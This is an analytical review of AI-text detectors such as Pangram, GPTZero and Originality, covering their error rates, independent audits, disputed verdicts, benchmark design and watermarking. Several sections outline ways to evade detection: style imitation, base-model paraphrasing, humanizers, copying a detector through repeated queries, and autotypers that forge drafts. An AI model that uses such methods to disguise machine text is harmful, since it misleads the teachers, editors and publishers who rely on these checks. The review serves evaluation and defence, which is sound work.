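Pangram released version 3.0 in December 2025, adding a measure of how much AI had helped with a text. Version 3.1 followed in January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*). In May, the company released version 3.3, which it had trained to catch more text from Claude 4.7 and from GPT-5.4 and later models. It replaced that version twice within five days, ending with 3.3.2. Pangram 4 was in use by September and 4.1 by November, so a test result for Pangram needs to include the version number.

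The figures below are the company's own, from Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, the model card for that version.

| Kind of text | Texts tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human academic writing in English | 62,971 | 0.02% wrongly flagged |
| Human creative writing, long | 10,495 | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
| Human poetry | 12,769 | 0.49% wrongly flagged |
| Machine academic writing | 48,443 | 0.00% missed |
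| Machine creative writing | 41,940 | 0.23% missed |
| Chatbot answers from LMArena | 2,536 | 1.50% missed |

Poems were about 25 times as likely as academic texts to be wrongly flagged. The company also warns of more false positives on bullet points, instruction manuals, reference lists, templated writing and dense mathematics. It tested the detector on both texts from the collections it trained on and texts from new sources. Its tables do not separate the two, so the rates may be better than a new user would get.

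The card also reports that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native speakers that detectors often flagged in 2023. That is encouraging, but the essays have been public since then, and the company itself cautions that developers can easily train on a published benchmark.

Pangram says its Pangram 4 detector catches 99.66% of machine texts and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human ones, or about one in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. The new model is six times as large as the old one. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a software vendor's blog post, adds that the false positive rate comes from a million English samples from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. That sample is large enough to make the rate precise for web pages, but the rate may not hold for student essays or prize-winning short stories.

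### Four detectors in August 2025

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited three commercial detectors and a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output. They had no financial ties to the companies. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had each of four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart to every passage. The table gives each detector's worst result across genres and, for misses, across models too. The longer texts are novel excerpts, résumés, news articles and blog posts, and the short ones are product and restaurant reviews.

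| Detector | Human texts flagged, longer | Human texts flagged, short | Machine texts missed, longer | Machine texts missed, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Originality | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 52% | 29% | 51% |

The RoBERTa row shows how unreliable an unchanged detector can become. A classifier of this kind had been right about 95% of the time on GPT-2 text. The commercial detectors had been retrained on modern text, and even the weakest did far better than RoBERTa.

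These rates make every detector look somewhat better than it is, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold after seeing the answers, separately for each genre. Pangram's thresholds ranged from .002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A teacher couldn't adjust the threshold this way without an answer key. But Jabarian and Imas also tried thresholds fixed in advance, and Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages stayed close to zero.

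Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest rate of false accusations it will accept. It would then set each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compare how many machine-written texts the detectors still catch. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept a high detection rate. Its results also largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words and on texts that the humanizer StealthGPT had rewritten. Neither Originality nor GPTZero was suitable for such short passages, and the humanizer weakened both. Jabarian and Imas do not expect the ranking to last, and call for regular public audits.

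### Checking against writing from before ChatGPT

The simplest independent check on false positives is to run a detector on writing too old to be AI-generated. Several research groups did this in 2026.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, counting only its high-confidence verdicts. It flagged virtually none in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. By 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme forbade AI. It flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. This gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use rather than bias against non-native writers, which many people would have blamed in 2023. The researchers found no sign that the false positive rate was higher for international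 applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave them free access to its product.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) criticize detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, but neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 2013 to 2015 research abstracts in their sample. Two studies used larger samples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran Pangram 4 on pages from its control period, and Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used published benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text*. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, includes a smaller check. The last column gives a 95% upper limit on the true rate, assuming independent texts.

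| Source | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 | 0 by either | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | 306 | 0 by either | 1.0% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

None of these samples is large enough to confirm a rate of one in 24,000, but all are consistent with it. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, and the team left out of its 9,687 texts anything not in English and anything whose human authorship it doubted. The web study had no tie to Pangram and got a similar result. It also found that Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of machine texts in languages other than English, a smaller share than in English.

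Desai and colleagues give another reason to think the signs of machine writing are real. They asked general-purpose language models that had not been trained for the task to judge the same texts. On more than 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts, as many as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one human text. A model built for other purposes would be unlikely to detect these signs if they were an accident of Pangram's training data.

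### Epoch AI's imitation test

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested what happens when a model tries to write like a particular person. It began with 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long. There were five from each of 99 well-known writers, divided equally among blogging, fiction and scientific writing.

Epoch AI then showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the five passages by each writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. It also turned the subject of each imitation into a plain request of a few words and gave that request to the same model. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts on matching subjects, so subject can't explain a difference between the two sets.

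| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Plain machine texts missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations missed | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blog posts missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Sixteen of Originality's 19 false positives were passages of fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages it checked. Pangram caught all 99 plain texts by GPT-5.5. An earlier version of Pangram caught only 34% of GPT-5.4's output in the tests by Ren and colleagues, so retraining seems to have closed that gap.

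The five sample passages made a large difference. Pangram had the most trouble with Gemini's imitations, and 16 of its 30 misses were among the 33 scientific passages Gemini wrote. GPTZero also did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 36%, while Originality did worst on GPT-5.5's scientific passages, missing 39%. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which may leave less room for a model's own habits.

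Epoch AI counted a machine text as caught only if the detector labelled it fully AI. Pangram and GPTZero can also return "Mixed", for text that is partly human. If "Mixed" also counts as caught, the share of imitations missed falls to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

Epoch AI lists several limits to the test. Each combination of genre and model has only 33 passages. Five passages by one writer are not fully independent, so finding zero false positives is weaker evidence than the same result from 495 separate writers would be. All the texts were about 500 words long, the detectors ran at their default settings, and their makers can update them at any time. The test covered only imitation as a way to evade detection, not paraphrasing tools or editing by hand. The choice of writers could also have affected the results in ways the test can't measure. The models may have known these writers'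 work from training, which would make them easier to imitate than an unknown student, and the detectors may have trained on some of the same public texts.

### When the signals reverse

A model trained enough on one author can reverse a detector's signal. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a two-part benchmark, StyloBench. For the literary part, they further trained small base models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain. Each model then continued real passages by its author. For the blog part, large chat models imitated bloggers after seeing one to three of their posts.

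The main experiments used seven non-commercial tests based on a reference model's probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of four of them, first on ordinary ChatGPT text and then on the imitations that caused the largest changes.

| Test | Ordinary ChatGPT text | GPT-4o imitating bloggers | Qwen3-4B imitating authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | .94 | .42 | .09 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | .99 | .58 | .09 |
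| Lastde | .97 | .07 | .63 |
| Entropy | .26 | .63 | .76 |

Log probability and Fast-DetectGPT scored .09, meaning they ranked the imitation as more human than the real author's prose 91% of the time. Entropy instead improved, from worse than guessing on ordinary text to moderately useful on literary imitations.

Gao and colleagues call this a feature-inversion trap. A feature may be higher in machine text than in human text for ordinary writing, but lower for imitations. To find the feature that reverses most strongly, they had GPT-2 read texts of both kinds and recorded the numbers it computes internally. Let $v_G$ be the difference between a machine text and a human text in ordinary writing, and $v_S$ the same difference for imitations. They looked for the direction $w$ that minimises

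$$\sum_i (w^\top v_{G,i})(w^\top v_{S,i}), \qquad \|w\| = 1$$

Each product is positive if the difference has the same sign in both kinds of writing and negative if it reverses. Suppose there are only two features and one pair of differences, $v_G = (1, 1)$ and $v_S = (1, -1)$. Machine text scores higher than human text on the first feature in both settings, so the product is 1. On the second feature, it scores higher in ordinary writing but lower in imitations, so the product is −1, the lowest possible. A detector that treated high scores on the second feature as a sign of machine text would rate the imitations as more human than the human text.

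Gao and colleagues then altered texts to remove meaning and style but keep the reversed feature, and measured how well each detector still worked. These measurements predicted how much each detector's performance would change on imitations, with a correlation of about .85. This supports their explanation, but the literary results may also have another cause. Famous books appear many times in language models' training data, so real Austen may be unusually predictable to a reference model. A test that treats predictable text as machine-written would therefore flag Austen's own writing but not the imitation.

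### Base-model text and what detectors measure

The literary imitators in StyloBench were also base models. As the first section explained, GPTZero and Pangram usually classify base-model text as human, even when the model isn't imitating an author. Xu and colleagues used this finding to develop Humanization by Iterative Paraphrasing, which rewrites machine text several times with a model whose writing stays close to a base model's. Unlike the attacks that use a detector's score as a reward, this method doesn't use a detector at all.

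Xu and colleagues tested it on 256 machine-written passages. With each round of rewriting, both detectors' scores moved towards human, while the meaning drifted further from the original. A language model rated how much of the meaning survived, and its ratings may have been too high. In one example, a news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle still got 9 out of 10 after the last round, even though the rewriting had changed a date from 2016 to 2018 and invented the detail that somebody had filmed the officers.

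Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments that help explain what the detectors respond to. In the first, they trained instruction-tuned models a little more on ordinary educational web pages. This training was not meant to evade detection, but it restored much of the human rating. In the second, they changed only a model's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each word. This did not reproduce the method's results, which suggests that post-training leaves traces beyond a preference for certain words.

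Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, reproduced the finding with base models from several families. They note that Pangram's technical report places base-model text outside the detector's scope. This limit affects the test's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is said to measure. These products are sold as detectors of AI writing, but the evidence suggests that they mostly detect AI assistants writing in roughly their usual manner.

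A "human" verdict is much weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict. Anand and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 98.5% of texts by post-trained models and 9.2% of texts by base models. If it passes practically all human texts, a pass is about 67 times as likely for a human text as for one by a post-trained model, which is strong evidence against an ordinary chatbot. For a base model the ratio is only 1.1, so a pass is almost no evidence against one. A flag is strong evidence of machine writing from either kind of model, as long as false positives are rare.

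Detector makers could add base-model text to their training data, as Dhingra and Pruthi urge. *DivEye* could detect such text after training on some of it. But base models are trained to match human text as closely as possible, so catching their output may mean wrongly flagging more human writing.

### Edited and humanized text

Karr and colleagues tested text that falls between human-written and machine-written by having Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, given only the abstract. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the edited versions of older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After a commercial humanizer rewrote the machine-edited and machine-written abstracts, both detectors missed at least 96% of them. Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who openly uses AI to polish a draft runs a greater risk than one who cheats and then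 uses a humanizer.

The risk is real, but the "polishing" in this experiment was quite heavy. The instructions asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Desai and colleagues point out that Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, while some benchmarks count a text as AI prose when a model has changed 2% of its words. The same verdicts can therefore produce very different error rates in different tests.

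The humanizer result is harder to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's finding that Pangram was robust to humanized text. But they used a different humanizer and different texts, and resistance to one humanizer is weak evidence of resistance to another. Pangram reports that versions 3.3 and 4 catch more humanized text than version 3.2.

Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Since it flagged none from 2013 to 2015, many of the flagged authors probably used AI. Some may instead have picked up its style, and the study can't distinguish the two cases.

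### Disputed verdicts in 2026

These questions became public in 2026, because people began to use detectors on named writers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram made agreements with the publishing platform Substack and with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes publishers using the detector to check manuscripts. In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work". Pangram had also flagged a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues add that the magazine *Granta*, which published a story from that prize whose author was accused of using AI, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked. The author was cleared of misconduct, and the story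 won the overall prize.

The most instructive case involves the essayist Freddie deBoer, whom a reader accused of using AI. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes submitting the same essay in different pieces:

| Text submitted | Pangram's verdict |
|---|---|
| The whole essay, about 5,000 words | 100% human, high confidence |
| One section of it, about 300 words | 100% AI, high confidence |
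| Smaller pieces of that section | 100% human |

deBoer denies using AI for anything published. The essay dates from about 2025, so its age can't settle the matter, but the verdicts contradict one another whoever wrote it. deBoer also found that machine text placed inside human text could pass as human, and that human text placed inside machine text could be flagged.

Part of the explanation is probably that Pangram divides long documents into segments before scoring them. The 300-word section was short enough to be scored alone, but inside the essay its words may have shared segments with the text around them. A classifier can score the same words differently when the surrounding text changes, especially if the score was close to a threshold.

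The way results are displayed makes such reversals look worse. As deBoer points out, many readers take "100% AI" to mean complete certainty, but the percentage is the share of the text that the detector attributes to AI. Confidence appears separately, and according to eesel AI, Pangram 4's model card states that it "is not a calibrated probability estimate". Readers therefore can't infer from a "high" confidence label how often the detector is right.

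The online publication Indicator searched for weak points in Pangram and built a set of 588 machine-written texts to exploit one it found. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Slight changes to a short passage could also reverse its verdict. The journalist who ran the audit was still fairly impressed with how well Pangram resisted attack overall, but warned against treating its verdicts as infallible.

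Other writers think most complaints are unfounded. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, collects alleged false positives that closer inspection did not support. One article argued that detectors are biased against the careful English of African writers, and Pangram flagged the article itself. Yet it flagged none of 150 articles that the same journal, the *Pan African Review*, had published before 2024. The share of articles flagged began to rise in 2024 and then climbed steeply. Whitcomb also ran Pangram on about 80,000 words of personal writing, including two unpublished novels from before ChatGPT, which cannot have been in the training data. It flagged none of this writing. This is a good test of one writer's style, but it can't show how the detector treats other people's.

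### How a very low error rate can coexist with real mistakes

One reason is that detectors check so many texts. At one error in 24,000, a platform that checks ten million human posts will wrongly flag about 417, and the people who wrote them have good reason to complain in public. Short passages are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. According to company figures cited by Whitcomb, Pangram 4 has a false positive rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words. If critics tried 5,000 human passages of that length, and the errors were independent, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false positive. A false positive found by searching is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector fails.

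A detector with a low average false positive rate can also have a high rate for a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one writer in 1,000 writes somewhat like an AI assistant, and that the detector wrongly flags 4% of that writer's texts and nobody else's. The average false positive rate is then 0.004%, almost exactly what Pangram reports for version 4. But over 20 essays, that writer has a 56% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The large samples above would reveal this only if they included many texts by the same people.

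The same flag can therefore be far more reliable in some cases than in others. Suppose 1% of the essays in a competition are machine-written and the detector catches 99.66% of them.

| | Chance of flagging a human text | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All writers together | 0.0041% | 0.4% |
| The unlucky writer | 4% | 80% |

An organiser who sees one flagged essay doesn't know which row applies. Running the detector on the writer's older work would help, particularly work from before ChatGPT. If it flags none of 50 old essays, a 4% rate is unlikely, because at that rate it would flag none of them only 13% of the time. If it flags several, the new flag means little. Drafts and revision histories, which Karr and colleagues recommend, also help because they record how the text was written, which a detector has to infer from the finished text.

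## How to design a test that models may be trained to pass

Goodhart's law applies to many tests of AI besides detectors. Test designers can hide a test, update it, put a secret signal in machine text, or ask for evidence of how somebody wrote a document. None of these removes the problem, but some make cheating much harder than others do.

### What a detector is supposed to measure

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for qualities, such as anxiety, that no single observation can establish. An anxiety questionnaire has poor construct validity if its scores mostly reflect how well people read.

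Perrone and Romano (2026) point out in *ARB* that standard benchmarks for detectors mix the question of where the content came from with the question of who chose the final wording. They took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and had four small open models make three machine versions: the model's own text, its rewrite of that text, and its rewrite of the human text. The table gives the share of each version that two detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

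| Detector | Model's own text | Model's text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

A model chose the final wording in both kinds of rewritten text, so a detector that measured wording should do about equally well on both. A detector that measured the origin of the content should flag only about 1% of the rewritten human texts. The results for these two detectors fit neither pattern. Perrone and Romano link part of the gap in results between the two kinds of text to how heavily the models changed each, so the detectors may partly be measuring how much human wording is left.

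Whether 15.1% is a good result depends on the rules. It means that Binoculars missed 85% of offenders if a university bans AI altogether, or wrongly flagged 15% of writers, 15 times the advertised false positive rate, if a journal allows language editing. The figures come from small models and from detectors that need no training. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers, which were trained on rewritten abstracts, detected nearly all such abstracts.

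A classifier can also learn something that has little to do with authorship. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one that separated human from machine solutions to mathematics problems. On a measure that combines misses and false flags, it scored .97 on held-back texts of the same kind but only .69 on the real test, which was mostly about business, finance and coding. One of its strongest clues was a "Final Answer" heading that DeepSeek-R1 adds to its solutions. The heading appeared in 93.6% of the training examples and in none of the test ones, so testing on more mathematics would not have exposed the classifier's reliance on it.

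### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, and all four occur in the detection of machine-written text.

Regressional failure happens because whatever scores best has probably been lucky as well as good. Suppose a university tries 20 detectors on 500 human essays. Each has a true false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. There is a 56% chance that at least one detector flags no more than one essay, an apparent rate of 0.2% or less. If the university buys that detector, it should still expect a rate of 1% on new essays. Labs that publish the best of many model variants benefit from the same effect, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed for LMArena.

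In extremal failure, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for unusual ones. Surprising wording is a reasonable sign of a human writer in ordinary texts, but Binoculars ranked the nonsense that Dubois and colleagues produced at high temperatures as more human than real prose.

Causal failure happens when someone changes a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. The student who replaced "devoid" with "without" lowered a checker's score from 18% to zero, even though the essay's author hadn't changed.

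The last kind, adversarial failure, requires a second party with a different aim. A university wants to know who wrote an essay, while a company selling a humanizer wants the essay to pass, so the company studies the detector and exploits whatever it measures. SHADE did this on a small scale when it learned to pass its substitute detector by writing shorter, plainer texts.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Testing on new texts corrects for luck, and a second threshold can catch abnormally high scores. Neither does much to stop an adversary, who can adapt to the new threshold too. Causal failure is always a risk for a detector that uses only the words.

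### A game in which the tester moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse the adversarial case as a game with two moves. The tester announces a rule, *f*. Everyone being tested then decides whether to change their features from *x* to some other value *y*, and chooses the *y* that pays best:

$$\max_y \; v\cdot \mathbf{1}[f(y)=\text{pass}] - c(x,y)$$

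Here *v* is the value of passing, the middle term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *c* is the cost of the change. The tester knows that people will do this, so chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after people have made their changes.

Suppose a detector scores essays from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more human-like text. Machine essays score at most 50 and human ones at least 60, so a threshold of 55 separates them perfectly if nobody rewrites an essay to raise its score. Now suppose a pass is worth \$30 to every writer and rewriting costs \$1 for each point gained. Every machine essay that starts at 25 or above will then pass, because raising its score to 55 costs at most \$30.

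The tester can fix this by raising the threshold to 81. The best machine essay would need \$31 of rewriting, so its owner gives up. A human essay that starts at 60 needs only \$21, so its author pays and passes. The detector is perfectly accurate again, but many honest people have had to rewrite their own work. Milli and colleagues (2019) studied this burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Students already bear it when they rephrase their own sentences to satisfy a checker.

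The fix also depends on the price of rewriting. If software cuts it to 10 cents a point, \$30 buys 300 points, more than the whole scale, so no threshold works. Nicks and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on their attack, and the trained model could then write any number of essays, so the cost per essay was close to zero. A defence therefore has to make passing expensive for cheats but not for everyone else.

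### Secret test sets

Benchmark organisers often hide the labels of the test texts and return only a score, but each score still reveals a little about the labels. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 texts, and a developer who has read none of them submits 400 sets of random labels. A typical set is right about 50% of the time, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The developer keeps the sets that scored above 50%, reverses every label in the sets that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each text. The vote will be right about 69% of the time on the hidden test, but the developer's guesses on new texts will still be right only about 50% of the time.

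Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* and propose a remedy. Their Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of five points, a random set would have to score more than three standard deviations above its expected value to change the published score, so the 400 submissions would reveal almost nothing. The drawback is that the mechanism also hides a real improvement of two points.

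The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced in a paper of that name, can be used for a wider range of questions. The developer measures something on the training data, and a program checks the result against the hidden data. If the two figures are close, the program returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure and deducts one from a fixed budget. It adds a little random noise to the threshold and to the hidden figure so the developer can't work out either exactly. A developer who measured 90% in training would be told 90% if the hidden figure was 89%, and roughly 70% if it was 70%. When the budget runs out, the organisers need new data.

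Both methods protect a score from luck and from overfitting to one set of texts, but neither protects a detector from a model trained to evade it. The StealthRL paraphraser learned changes that also work on texts it has never seen, so testing it on a new, secret set of essays would only show that it still evades detection.

### Secret detectors

A company can slow attackers down by hiding the detector as well as the test texts, but anyone who can submit texts and see the results can train a copy of the detector. Perrone and Romano cite GradEscape (2025), in which Meng and colleagues built such copies and used them to train a rewriting model that evaded commercial detectors. Limiting the number of submissions slows copying, but a school with thousands of essays also needs to make many submissions.

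Secrecy also makes a detector harder to audit, and some faults are easy to miss even in public detectors. Researchers usually alter machine texts to see whether detectors still catch them, and compare them with unaltered human writing. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both in the same ways, including by inserting invisible characters. The table shows how the invisible characters affected the simple test based on average log probability.

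| Human texts | Machine texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | .75 |
| Unaltered | Altered | .996 |
| Altered | Altered | .58 |

The detector was reacting to the invisible characters, but in the usual kind of study the alteration would seem to have made it nearly perfect. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, it flagged 98% of the altered ones, and in a second collection it flagged all 1,440. A better detector could make this error more often. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts with a small reference model and 99.9% with the larger pair of models that its makers recommend.

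Once Shill and Nandi had found the fault, they easily brought false flags back to 1% by removing the invisible characters before scoring. They could look for the fault because they had the code for all nine detectors and could run nearly 250,000 scores. Someone accused because of a secret detector has much less to examine, and may never learn that a hidden character caused the flag.

### Contests with new texts every year

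Instead of hiding a test, organisers can keep replacing it. PAN, which runs contests in text forensics, and ELOQUENT, which evaluates language models, do this together. PAN's participants build detectors, and ELOQUENT's write machine texts meant to fool them. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report on the 2025 round, which had 24 detectors and 13 new test sets of 22 texts each. (Another passage of the overview counts ten experiments from five teams.)

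The best detector averaged 0.99 across five measures. The best baseline, a simple classifier that counts short sequences of words, scored 0.92, and most of the 24 entries did not beat it. DivEye's makers entered a detector based on the same surprisal measurements, which came 17th with 0.89. The winner, Dominik Macko, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model and chose the version that did best on 2,000 texts from other datasets. Choosing it this way guards against the mistake Condrey made with the mathematics solutions. Macko's detector still missed 42% of the texts rewritten by an automatic paraphraser, although the paraphraser had badly damaged many of them.

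The writers trying to evade detection improved as well. About 63% of the texts in the hardest new test set fooled the average detector, though Macko's detector performed well on that set. Creo, Hormazábal-Lagos and colleagues (2025), in *Fake It ’Til You Make It Human*, came second among the writers with an evasion score of .642, compared with .037 for unmodified GPT-3.5 text.

The organisers made the task harder for 2026. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), they told the models to imitate particular human authors and added surprises to the test set, such as unfamiliar models. Condrey's detector came seventh with a mean score of .887.

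*UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the entries that took the top five places on the writers' side of the contest. Galat and Rizoiu retrained a detector on texts made with the methods that had won in 2025, after which those methods fooled it no more than 2.5% of the time. Texts in a style that the detector had not trained on fooled it about 80% of the time. Adding human writing in a similar style to the training data didn't help, and the figure rose to 85%. But the same kind of text fooled a separate group of detectors, trained on the contest's own data, only 19% of the time. The tests covered just 20 topics and one model, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results suggest that retraining closes known gaps quickly, and that using several differently trained detectors may help more than repeatedly retraining one.

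Renewing a test every year makes it hard to tell whether detection is getting better or worse. The 2025 winner's .99 and Condrey's .887 come from different detectors and different texts, so the gap between them means very little. Condrey also ran the 2026 detector on the 2025 texts, where it scored .979, compared with an AUROC of .891 on the new ones. The new texts were harder for that detector, but part of the gap may come from its training data, which reused some news articles from the year before.

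It helps to keep every entry as a frozen program, as PAN does, so that the organisers can run an old detector on new texts and measure how much it has aged. Testing a new detector on old texts is less reliable, because it may have been trained on those texts after they became public.

### Scores that reward the wrong detector

Even with new texts, a contest can set a poor target through the way it combines its measures. One entry in the 2025 round flagged every human text as machine-written. It still scored .870, slightly above the .863 of the Binoculars baseline, which flagged 26% of human texts. The ranking did not count false positives separately, and machine texts heavily outnumbered human ones, so a detector could do well by flagging everything. The entry's AUROC was .864, so it ranked the texts fairly well and mostly needed a different threshold.

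Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, propose a score that would punish such an entry severely. Their benchmark, SHIELD, replaces ordinary AUROC with a version that gives most weight to low false positive rates, with the weight halving for every five percentage points. It then multiplies the result by a stability score:

$$\text{stability} = 2^{-\sigma/0.1}$$

*σ* is the standard deviation of the false positive rate across different models or kinds of writing. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points halves the score. Because the two parts are multiplied, high average accuracy can't make up for an erratic false positive rate. The table compares two detectors on text from a Mistral model.

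| Detector | AUROC | Weighted AUROC | Stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | .906 | .594 | .462 | .274 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | .892 | .621 | .621 | .386 |

Binoculars wins on AUROC but clearly loses on the combined score. SHIELD also varies the difficulty, from texts with 10% of their words changed to texts with all of them changed. Random word substitutions lowered the combined scores of six detectors that need no training by about 80% on average, while the score of RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser, improved.

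SHIELD has weaknesses too. Its stability score uses the best threshold for each kind of text, but a school has to choose one threshold and keep it. Its machine texts are human texts that a model rephrased, and a journal that allows language editing might count those as human. A detector trained to score well on SHIELD could therefore flag many of that journal's papers as machine-written.

### Watermarks

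A watermark is a hidden signal that a model's developer adds while the model is writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe the best-known method. A secret key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each position, and the program makes the green words somewhat more likely. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If *g* of a text's *T* words are green, the test statistic is

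$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

A human text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. If a text contains 140, *z* is 5.7, and the chance of a human text containing that many by accident is less than one in 100 million.

The developer can publish everything about this method except the key. The developer can also calculate the false positive rate from how the key divides the vocabulary, so nobody has to collect a representative sample of human writing. No other detection method described so far has this advantage. However, the test shows only that a particular company's model chose many of the words, so it would also flag a student's own draft if that model had polished it.

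Paraphrasing weakens the signal. If a rewrite leaves a quarter of the excess green words, the text has 110 instead of 140, and *z* is 1.4, which about one human text in 12 would reach. A text ten times as long with the same proportion of green words would still have a *z* of 4.5, strong enough to convince most people. Watermarks therefore suit long documents better than short answers.

*Stylometric Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Niess and Kern, 2024) puts the signal in the writing style instead. A key controls features such as the first letter of each sentence. The key depends on the meaning of the previous sentence, which should survive small edits. With three or more sentences, the false positive and false negative rates were both 2%. After translation into another language and back, the test needed at least seven sentences to do about as well. A 2% false positive rate is too high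 for most schools, though longer texts should lower it.

The larger difficulty is getting model developers to cooperate. Niess and Kern acknowledge that watermarking works best when a few large companies control most of the models, because those companies could adopt it voluntarily or under regulation. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out, and a company that adds one on its own risks losing customers who don't want their text identified. Technical research continues, and *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) includes text watermarking among that year's tasks.

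### Drafts and typing records

People can also forge the drafts and revision histories that might clear a wrongly accused writer. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, describes a *New York Times* investigation into "autotypers", programs that enter a finished essay into a document over several hours, with fake typos and deletions. Some companies sell tools both for detecting AI text and for disguising it. Grammarly offers teachers a tool that checks a document's history for signs of AI, and the same app can generate text and make it sound human. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's parent company, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

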